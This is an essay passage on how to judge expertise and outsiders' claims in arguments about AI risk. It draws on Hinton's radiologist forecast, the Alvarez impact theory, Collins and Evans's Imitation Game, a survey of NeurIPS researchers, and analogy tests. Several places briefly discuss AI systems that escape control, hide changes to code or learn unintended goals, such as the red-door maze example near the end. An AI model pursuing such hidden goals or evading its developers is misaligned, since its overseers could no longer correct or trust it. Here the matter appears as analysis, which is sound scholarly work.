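Watson objects that Ballantyne separates fields too sharply. Many of them overlap, and people who work in one learn a good deal about neighbouring fields. For example, a haematologist in charge of a patient may reasonably reject an oncologist's advice to do a bone marrow transplant, because the patient is too badly nourished to survive it. The haematologist isn't claiming to know more about cancer, and colleagues wouldn't call this trespassing on oncology. Watson thinks people's authority outside their own field depends on how far the two fields overlap on the particular problem.

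A computer security researcher who discusses how an AI system might escape its developers' control is speaking about machine learning, a field close to their own, but has no special authority on whether humanity would recover from a collapse. Shared vocabulary can make two fields look closer than they are. Economists and machine learning researchers both talk about agents that maximize something, so a reader should ask whether the economist knows how the AI systems in question are trained.

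Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but they think a justified trespasser also needs to know whom to defer to and how. This means taking the existing opinions and the shape of the debate seriously and being careful about dissent. People learn this through long experience in a field, so outsiders almost always lack it. An outsider who has read the papers may not know, for example, that specialists quietly stopped believing a famous result years ago. In a young field, even insiders may not have had time to meet this demanding standard.

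The economist Noah Smith is more hostile to the idea of epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. In practice, groups of people vouch for one another as experts and deny that outsiders can judge them. This often works well, as in chemistry, where the experts can make things happen that cranks cannot. But a group can also occupy a subject without the knowledge it claims, which Smith calls epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists, who promised testable predictions and did not deliver them, and a school of macroeconomists who gave bad advice after the 2008 financial crisis.

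Ballantyne partly answers this, because he defines an expert by evidence and skill, not by membership of a field. If the squatters have neither, an outsider can ignore them, but it is difficult to find out whether that is so. Smith himself observes that the people who exposed the string theorists and the macroeconomists came mostly from adjacent fields, which supports Watson's view that people in neighbouring fields make the best critics.

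Smith also complains that Ballantyne counts the harms of trespassing and ignores the benefits. He cites a study by Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier, who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough for people to wear. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. This is good evidence that outsiders come up with new ideas, but most new ideas about advanced AI can't be tested as easily as a new idea for a knee pad. The study therefore gives much more reason to listen to outsiders' suggestions than to accept their conclusions.

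*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who try to judge between rival experts come very close to trespassing themselves. A reader might distrust one expert because of a financial interest without knowing enough to tell whether the other expert's interests are any less corrupting. This is a serious problem for readers trying to decide which expert to believe. Asking which fields a claim draws on, and whether the speaker has worked in them, is a more modest task that mostly requires public facts.

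### When nobody holds the ground

No field has studied superintelligence, so someone could argue that nobody trespasses by talking about it. The principle seems to allow this, because under it people should lower their confidence when another field has evidence or skills they lack, and here no field has enough of either.

No single field covers the whole question of what risks a future technology poses, but most parts of the question belong to established fields, and an argument about it usually draws on several of them. Someone who says that AI systems will want to survive because selection favours survivors is making a claim about evolution. Someone who says that companies will race to build such systems whatever the danger is relying on economics, and a prediction that governments would never agree to stop them belongs to international relations. Experts in each of these fields could say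 whether the speaker has understood it correctly.

Similarly, nobody had studied COVID-19 in its early months, but virologists knew about other coronaviruses and epidemiologists knew how infections spread. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields have different duties in such a situation, and that conduct that would be irresponsible on the subject of vaccines "may be obligatory with regard to the coronavirus." Smith gives the example of Zeynep Tufekci, who publicly challenged the early official advice on masks and turned out to be right. He admits that other outsiders played down the virus or spread false claims about vaccines. Outsiders have better reasons to speak when a problem is new, but it is no easier to tell which of them are reliable. Watson concedes that even a panel of experts from neighbouring fields helps little when the specialists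 are unsure.

Anyone who gives a single probability of human extinction from AI has left their field at some point, whether they are a machine learning researcher guessing about politics or a political scientist guessing about machine learning. The complaint that someone "isn't an AI expert" can therefore count against them on a particular premise, but it can't settle the overall dispute for either side. Everyone lacks evidence about the steps that connect the premises, such as how a government would respond to a system far more capable than its officials, so everyone has reason to be less confident about those steps.

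### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind present AI. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, although in the longer version printed by Inside Story he said it might take ten.

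The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosing images, which he was well qualified to judge. But his advice about training radiologists depended on many things he had not studied, including what radiologists do all day.

Ten years later, the United States does not have enough radiologists. Their number grew by about 10% over the decade, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The periods differ, but both figures show growth. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and a recruitment site counted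 7,469 open posts in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. (The shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area described by Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, is of imaging technicians, who have a different job.)

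Several things kept radiologists in work, and an expert on neural networks might know none of them. Gans reports that diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time, and that they also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. Regulators require a new approval when a company retrains a model. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty system could harm many patients. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand also rose, with caseloads up 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging faster and cheaper.

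Hinton's prediction about image reading has done better than his advice, though it was too optimistic about speed. When Gans wrote, most of the available models looked for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them for a day's work. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, September 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and some that write a preliminary interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now says that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the pace but right about the direction. AI Forecast Ledger marks his forecast as missed, but it graded him on demand for radiologists and their numbers, which tests his advice more than his prediction.

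The advice may have done some harm. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. This is the kind of damage DiPaolo has in mind, because a student in 2016 could see that Hinton was a great authority on AI but could not easily see that the future of a medical career was a separate subject. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so hospitals that had followed his advice could not have undone the effects quickly.

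### Alvarez and the dinosaurs

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez was studying a thin layer of clay near Gubbio in Italy. It marked the end of the age of the dinosaurs, and he wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father Luis, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, suggested measuring the iridium in it. This metal is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. If meteorite dust falls at a steady rate, the amount of iridium in the clay would show how long the layer took to form.

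Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, nuclear chemists at Berkeley, measured iridium at about thirty times the background level, far more than a steady fall of dust could explain. Clay of the same age from Denmark and New Zealand also had unusually high levels. In 1980 the four of them proposed in the journal *Science* that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight, killing plants and starving the animals that depended on them.

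Many palaeontologists objected that the fossils showed a gradual decline. In the *New York Times* in 1988, Luis Alvarez dismissively compared palaeontologists to stamp collectors. But the evidence increasingly supported him. In 1982 two palaeontologists, Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, had already explained why a sudden extinction can look gradual. Fossils are scarce, so the last known fossil of a rare species will usually be older than its last living member. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. Most specialists now accept that the impact was the main cause of the extinction, although some think volcanic eruptions in India also played a large part.

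Alvarez's claim, like Hinton's, had two parts. The first, that an asteroid had struck the Earth, needed physics, chemistry and geology, and his team had expertise in all three. The second, that the impact had killed the dinosaurs, also needed palaeontology, which the team lacked, so Alvarez was outside his field. He was right, but until palaeontologists had done more work, he was more confident than his evidence justified.

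### What could have told them apart

A reader in 1980 or 2016 could not have used manner to decide whether to trust Alvarez or Hinton, since both were extremely sure of themselves and Alvarez was ruder. Distance from their own fields would have misled the reader too, because Hinton was talking about a use of his own invention, while Alvarez had moved from particle physics to dinosaurs.

The people working or speaking with them were a better clue. Alvarez published with a geologist and two chemists who could have stopped him if he had misunderstood the rocks or the measurements. Hinton was on stage with two other AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and Gans recalls no pushback from either of them. Gans admits he also found the argument compelling at the time. He changed his mind when he and his co-authors researched radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines*. The book,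 published in 2018, well before either of Hinton's deadlines, lists five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term. A radiologist could have explained much of this to anyone who asked in 2016.

The evidence also differed. Alvarez's team brought a measurement that palaeontologists did not have, and other laboratories could repeat it on clay from other places. Hinton also had good evidence, the rapid progress of deep learning on images, but his advice depended on a further step that this evidence did not support. Wrong advice from him could also do more harm than a false asteroid theory, which would have wasted some geologists' time.

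These clues are easy to find in hindsight, and we can't tell from a few famous cases how often they work. Pauling's case shows how one of them can fail. In 1976, he and a medical colleague, the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived much longer than 1,000 similar patients from hospital records. But they had not assigned patients to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. When doctors at the Mayo Clinic ran randomized trials, they found no benefit. Pauling needed someone who knew how to design a trial, and Cameron had not learned that from treating cancer. A physicist who writes about AI with a machine learning researcher may have the same problem if their main claim is about how governments will behave.

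## Finding out what kind of expertise the speaker has

A speaker may have a real connection with the right field and still lack the knowledge in it that a claim depends on, as Cameron did. A journalist who has interviewed AI researchers for ten years, a student who has read their papers and an engineer who trains their models may sound equally confident about the same system, but they know it in different ways.

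Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two of the sociologists who wrote about the Cumbrian sheep farmers, ranked these ways of knowing in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in Physics World, describes their ranking from lowest to highest. The table adds an example from AI to each level.

| Rung | What the person knows | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Enough to answer a question in a pub quiz | Knowing that "GPT" stands for "generative pre-trained transformer" |
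| Popular understanding | What serious journalism and popular books explain | Being able to explain that a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text |
| Primary-source knowledge | What the research papers contain | Having read Turner's theorem about power-seeking and knowing what it assumes |
| Interactional expertise | The field's language and judgements, but not how to do its work | A reporter or philosopher who has spent years among AI researchers and can argue with them about the weak points of an experiment |
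| Contributory expertise | How to do the field's work and add to it | A researcher who trains models, or who designs tests of them that other researchers use |

Anyone can reach the first three levels by reading alone, but the top two require spending time with people who do the work. The same person can be at different levels in different fields. Pinker is a contributory expert in psychology, but the commenter who complained that he had never shown familiarity with instrumental convergence implicitly placed him no higher than popular understanding in AI safety.

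### Why reading the papers falls short

Papers leave out much of what their authors know, often because the authors have not noticed that it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from circuit diagrams naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a group whose laser worked copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which gave them a much better chance of success. They did not need to know why this helped, and the explanation was published only later.

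Reading papers also doesn't show an outsider which ones specialists ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves (tiny distortions of space that accelerating masses send out), published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking scientists in the field about it and finding that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had lost so much credibility by then that specialists didn't read the paper. An outsider could not have learned this from the paper itself, which in 2015 still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

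Collins later sent a few of these physicists a critique of their methods by a university physics professor. One admitted, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper", but the physicists chose not to study the critique. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were to a small group of people who cited one another, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Some knew they might be missing an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne think specialists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another.

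This account probably fits gravitational-wave physics better than AI. Anyone can question a language model, and many people can run experiments on one, whereas outsiders have no such access to a four-kilometre detector. A careful outsider can therefore find out directly some of what Collins had to learn by talking with physicists. But the leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so even someone who reads everything they publish will miss a lot.

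*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes an argument from 2000 that shows what interactional expertise allows a person to do. Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise enough, and that the greater length of the full-sized detectors would provide the rest of the improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. Barish said it had not, and agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, but only of a kind that hard work would remove. Someone who had only read about LIGO would probably not have known to ask. Collins still thought the decision should stay with Barish, who had to take responsibility for it.

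### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a variant of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In their Imitation Game everyone is human:

1. A judge who can do the field's work writes questions about it.
2. Two hidden people answer. One can do the work, and the other pretends to be able to.
3. The judge compares the answers and tries to say who is who.
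4. In some versions, the researchers then send the questions and answers to further judges, who also guess.

The researchers can also swap the roles. Blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, so sighted judges should do no better than chance at spotting a blind person who pretends to see. Few sighted people have spent long among the blind, so blind judges should usually identify a sighted person who pretends to be blind. Collins calls these two set-ups "chance" and "identify" in slides hosted by Caltech.

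The best-known experiments used colour blindness. Colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges could not tell them from people who did, according to the team's own account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The team's explanation was that colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives. A reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) found it strange to treat ordinary eyesight as an expertise. But colour-blind people cannot have learned to talk about red and green by seeing the difference, so the experiments are good evidence that people can learn this kind of fluency from language alone. Few commentators on AI, however, have had a lifetime of practice in the language of the field.

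Collins then played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist asked him and a fellow physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine others in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

The experiment was very small, with one pretender and nine judges, and its rules helped the pretender. The organisers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about personal history, and an editor removed obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans had argued that many physicists do not need mathematics. The Physics World reviewer checked this with an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

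In 2015 Collins tried a more elaborate version with eight new questions. He answered them along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer one to four points without knowing who had written it, for a maximum total of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
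|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists had heard talks by colleagues down the corridor, and at least one had reviewed papers and served on committees in the field, but they did only slightly better than the social scientists. The right-hand column, which matters more to a lay reader of arguments about AI, shows that the two newcomers could not tell the specialists from anyone else. Physicists from elsewhere were not reliably better. Of two who marked the answers later, one gave the specialists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19, and the other gave every group between 17 and 19. There were very few markers, but their results suggest that readers should find out how a speaker learned the subject before trusting their own impression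 of the answers.

The 2015 game also showed that interactional expertise fades. Collins had spent less time with the physicists since the mid-2000s. He marked down their answers about why a future detector should go underground because he thought the main problem was changes in air density. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but by 2015 specialists worried more about ripples in the ground. He had also lost track of the people in the field. When the first detection came in September 2015, he looked at emails from 45 scientists and knew only 20 of them, even roughly. AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics did, so a commentator who left a laboratory three years ago may already be out of date.

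Later games have mostly compared social groups, such as Christians and non-Christians, and reveal little about any individual. A European grant of about €2.26 million funded a programme of games from 2011 to 2016, and Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) lists partners from Palermo to Uppsala. In *The modified imitation game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Blind people, sighted mobility specialists and sighted people who rarely met anyone blind then judged the transcripts. Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge through immersion, which supports the central idea. Nobody seems to have repeated the physics test with a large sample of outsiders and specialists.

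### Whether a language model's fluency counts

Collins and Evans define interactional expertise by immersion in a community's conversation, and they treat passing the imitation game only as evidence of it. A strong language model might well pass a written game from which the organisers have removed the personal questions, but passing would not be enough to make it an interactional expert. Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack this immersion because they learn from written text, while specialists settle new questions largely by talking.

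Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested how easily fluency can mislead. They gave a custom version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers about the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours, and the model needed no retraining. Experts scored the ordinary version's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10 and the altered version's mostly 0. The altered version's answers were just as fluent and detailed, and a user would have had no sign that anyone had changed it.

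They also asked a range of models to write a paper about an invented discovery, in which a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralled into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system. The prompt did not ask the models to check the discovery, so it tested their willingness to object as well as their knowledge. Newer models may do better.

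There is also some evidence that models can learn what experts leave unsaid. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared ways of training novice tutors to respond to students' mistakes. In one condition the guidance came from interviews with expert tutors, and in others a model inferred it from conversations that included expert and novice responses. The paper concluded that models can explain experts' methods better than the experts themselves can. Recorded conversations can therefore contain some tacit knowledge, and a model with access to years of a laboratory's meetings might learn a good deal of what Collins learned. Collins and Thorne accept that this could happen but think such a model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

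For a reader, the model's reliability on topics where the written record is thin, disputed or old matters more than whether it has real interactional expertise. Much of the literature on advanced AI fits that description. Models have also made fluency weaker evidence of a person's expertise, because a speaker can now use one to write an essay in a specialist's vocabulary in a few minutes. An unscripted exchange with a specialist, like the one between Collins and Barish, is much harder to fake.

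### What people bring from other fields

Many people who argue about AI have contributory expertise in another field. Referred expertise is skill or experience gained in one field and applied in another, and Collins and colleagues now divide it into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is technical skill used in a new field. It requires interactional expertise in that field, because the person has to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Referred discrimination is skill at judging scientists, which requires no understanding of the new science. For example, an experienced research manager knows that people who champion an approach often insist that it is simple and ready to use and that its rivals will never work.

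*Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives an example of the technical kind. Before gravitational waves were first detected, some astrophysicists joined the community searching for them, learned its language and applied what they already knew. A person can also help without learning the language. For example, a mathematician can solve an equation for a laboratory without knowing what it is for, as long as someone in the laboratory takes responsibility for using the answer properly.

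A physicist who turns to AI has experience with noisy measurements and mathematical models, which could help in judging whether a graph of improving test scores supports someone's forecast. That experience is enough to check the mathematics, but judging the forecast also requires knowing what the test measures and whether its questions were in the AI models' training data. People who work with those models are the best source for that information.

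A security engineer who says that thieves could steal a model from a company's servers speaks as a contributory expert. The claim that the model itself would try to escape is different, because it depends on how training shapes what models do. An engineer who has not learned this may expect developers to fix the problem by changing a line of code, when it may be a tendency that they cannot locate.

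Economists are working within their field when they discuss Carlsmith's second premise, about the incentives to build powerful systems, but modelling the AI system itself is outside it and requires technical referred expertise. An economist who has sat on many grant committees may also have enough referred discrimination to doubt a company's claim that its safety method is ready, without being able to say what is wrong with the method.

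The Physics World reviewer thinks Collins and Evans undervalue referred expertise. He thinks a physicist from another specialty would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the Imitation Game, because the physicist knows how to do physics. The low scores of the astronomers and astrophysicists in 2015 are only weak evidence against this, because those scientists were answering questions about one specialty from memory, whereas a referee has time to read, calculate and look things up. An outsider with strong technical skills may therefore be a better critic of a written argument about AI than of a live discussion.

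### How strict the definition should be

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) argue in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that the concept has become too narrow. They want to return to Collins and Evans's original 2002 definition, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse the field as a sociologist. They argue that people do well in an Imitation Game by sounding like insiders, when the best reason to include outsiders is often their different perspective. They also believe that interactional experts can contribute directly to a science, which Collins and Evans mostly deny.

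Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game, and that few people could spend as long in a field as Collins did. But they reject the looser definition, which they call "interactional expertise lite". Their test case is the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had strong views and a great deal at stake, but they had not spent time among the specialists and could not tell which papers to take seriously. Collins and Evans want a definition that does not make them experts on vaccine safety, and they suggest four checks for anyone who claims interactional expertise:

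- What questions from a specialist would the person fail to answer, and does their argument depend on the answers?
- How long have they spent in conversation with the field's core researchers?
- Does the standard that counts them as an expert ever exclude anyone?
- Can they recognize, without an explanation, which publications the specialists find credible?

Plaisance and Kennedy's view is better for deciding whom to invite to a discussion, since a patient or a farmer may notice something everyone else has missed. Collins and Evans's stricter definition is more useful for deciding how much to rely on someone's word, because a lively conversation with researchers is weak evidence that a person can judge their work.

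The last check assumes that one community can say which papers are credible. American Scientist objects that the whole scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant, but less well when several compete. In the lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects, judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooled analysis of earlier studies. Experts from each field could have passed an Imitation Game in their own specialty without helping the judges choose. The later idea of target expertise names this problem, but people still have to agree on which fields are relevant. In disputes about AI, a machine learning researcher and a safety researcher may both be contributory experts and still disagree about whose expertise the question needs.

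### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Many people treat machine learning researchers as the experts on the dangers of AI because they build the systems. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked how well they knew the research on those dangers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of those who stated their occupation, two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported the survey.

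Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| *AI safety* | | |
| AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
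| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% | 80% |
| *Machine learning* | | |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression (estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data) | 43% | 26% |
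| Markov random fields (a statistical model of how neighbouring variables depend on one another) | 41% | 44% |

In Field's survey, 21% of the researchers said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it. Another 16% or so must have known a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the term. Even so, most of these researchers did not know one of the central ideas in the case for worry. An AI researcher is not necessarily an expert on AI safety, just as a software developer may know little about computer security.

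Critics of safety researchers make the reverse charge, that these researchers worry about machines they do not understand. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew the safety terms better than the other groups did and the machine learning terms slightly less well. This is weak evidence for the charge, since a person can train a language model without ever using a Markov random field. The group was also tiny. The occupation percentages fit a total of 86 answers, which would include eight safety researchers. Their average scores on the belief questions are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions. It would be more useful to ask whether a particular safety researcher has trained or tested a model.

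People who knew the safety terms tended to be slightly more concerned. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The gap was wider on a more specific question. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

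Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the survey fits other explanations equally well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the subject silly soon stop reading. The few safety researchers, who were both knowledgeable and concerned, could also produce part of the correlation by themselves. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

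The survey included a small experiment on this point, in which Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and one was a magazine article that did not mention extinction or human-level AI. None clearly changed people's opinions. This counts against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument, but only 87 people got far enough to be counted, or about 22 for each reading. A five-minute excerpt also teaches much less than studying a field. A better experiment would teach sceptics the main ideas over several weeks and teach worried people more machine learning, then see whether either group changed its mind.

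A reader can fairly ask whether a sceptical machine learning researcher can state the argument they reject in a form its supporters would accept, and should not dismiss the researcher as merely uninformed before doing so. Yet 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people who don't know the terms are often still somewhat concerned.

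### Contributory expertise in something nobody has built

If contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, it is hard to see how anyone could have it for superintelligence. Gravitational-wave physicists were once in a similar position. They had no confirmed detection until 2015, but they were already contributory experts in trying to detect the waves, because they had spent decades building instruments, measuring noise and catching one another's mistakes.

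Some safety researchers are contributory experts in the same sense. They can design a test that catches a model hiding its changes to a program, or train a model to have a known flaw and see whether colleagues can find it. But the physicists also had a well-tested theory of what they were looking for, and no equally well-tested theory predicts how a superintelligence would differ from the models researchers can test now.

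When these researchers make claims about superintelligence, they are therefore using referred expertise, but they cannot meet the usual condition for it because nobody works with a superintelligence. An astrophysicist who joined LIGO, by contrast, could learn from people who worked on the detectors every day. Collins and Evans suspect that the language of a field decays or becomes distorted when its speakers lose touch with those who do the work. If they are right, a group that discusses future systems without testing its ideas on present ones could become very fluent without becoming more reliable. That is a reason to give more weight to researchers who say which of their ideas about superintelligence they have tried on existing models, and which of those failed.

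## Testing an intuition borrowed from another field

Nobody can study a superintelligence, so people who argue about one often reason from something they can study. Pinker reasons from the evolution of human motives. Others compare AI systems to employees whose bosses cannot watch them, or to the perfectly consistent agents of decision theory. Each argument takes a claim that specialists in another field understand well and applies it to AI, where it is less well understood. The research on transfer showed that people easily miss useful parallels and apply false ones, so a reader should check the parallel before relying on it.

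### How to test an analogy

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual form of an argument by analogy: two things are alike in some known ways, one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid used this kind of argument to suggest that other planets might have inhabitants, because like the Earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons.

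The philosopher Mary Hesse developed an influential test for these arguments in 1966. Three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes help explain it. The positive analogy is the known similarities between the source and the target, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source that the target may or may not share. In Reid's argument, Mars's orbit belongs to the positive analogy, its greater distance from the sun to the negative, and life to the neutral.

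Hesse required the known similarities to be causally related, in the source, to the feature being inferred, and she ruled out any analogy in which the target lacks something essential to that cause. Counting similarities against differences can't replace this test. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among lines, and swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. Physicists once learned a lot about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable when they found that friction can create heat, because the theory of fluids depends on the total amount of fluid staying the same.

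Her rules are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods, but it was still a good argument.

Bartha's own account, from 2010, has two conditions. First, in the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature by a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, no known difference may break that connection in the target. Suppose someone knows that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would write out the proof for squares, list its assumptions, and check whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions.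 The only differences between boxes and rectangles that matter are those that affect the proof.

A reader can turn this into five steps:

1. State the claim as a specialist in the source field would.
2. Ask whether specialists in that field accept it.
3. List the features that make it true there.
4. Check which of those features AI systems share.
5. Look for direct evidence about AI that makes the analogy unnecessary.

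Franklin followed his list of similarities with the fifth step: "Let the experiment be made."

An analogy that passes the first four steps may still prove less than its author wants. Many good scientific analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, which Bartha distinguishes from showing that it has some particular probability. Charles Darwin thought the comparison with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he then spent years collecting other evidence. Arguments about AI often go straight from an analogy to a forecast.

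### Evolution and unintended goals

People who worry about AI often point out that evolution favoured people who had many surviving descendants, yet people use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a careful version of the argument. Developers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network to raise it. The resulting system may itself search for ways to reach a goal that nobody has written down, and that goal only has to produce good scores during training. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a system rewarded for reaching doors might learn to seek red things instead, and its developers would notice only when the doors changed colour.

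Evolution is their example of this. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, but it produced human brains that plan for many other things, and few people care how common their genes become.

Biologists accept the factual claim. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made it a principle of their field that people act on habits and desires that once helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than aiming at reproduction itself. But a biologist would object to the wording because, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, evolution has no goals for humans to betray. The argument still holds if we reword it to say that a process that favours one thing can produce a mind that pursues another.

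The next two steps are harder. The table lists the features that matter in the human case.

| Feature of human evolution | Does AI training share it? | Type of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The process favours whatever does well on one measure | Yes, it favours behaviour that scores well | Positive |
| People now live in conditions unlike those that shaped them | Yes, users set tasks that never came up in training | Positive |
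| Selection changes genes, and every brain then learns from scratch | No, training directly changes the network that developers release | Negative |
| Nobody foresees the result or corrects it | No, developers test and retrain, though they miss things | Negative |
| People have lasting goals and plan to reach them | Agents pursue the tasks they get, but it is unclear whether they have lasting goals of their own | Neutral |

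Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the third row invalidates the comparison. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Genes set up the learning process, and a person's experience determines most of what genes do not. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two systems of the same design that learned from different data than one trained system that moved to a new environment, so we should expect them to behave differently.

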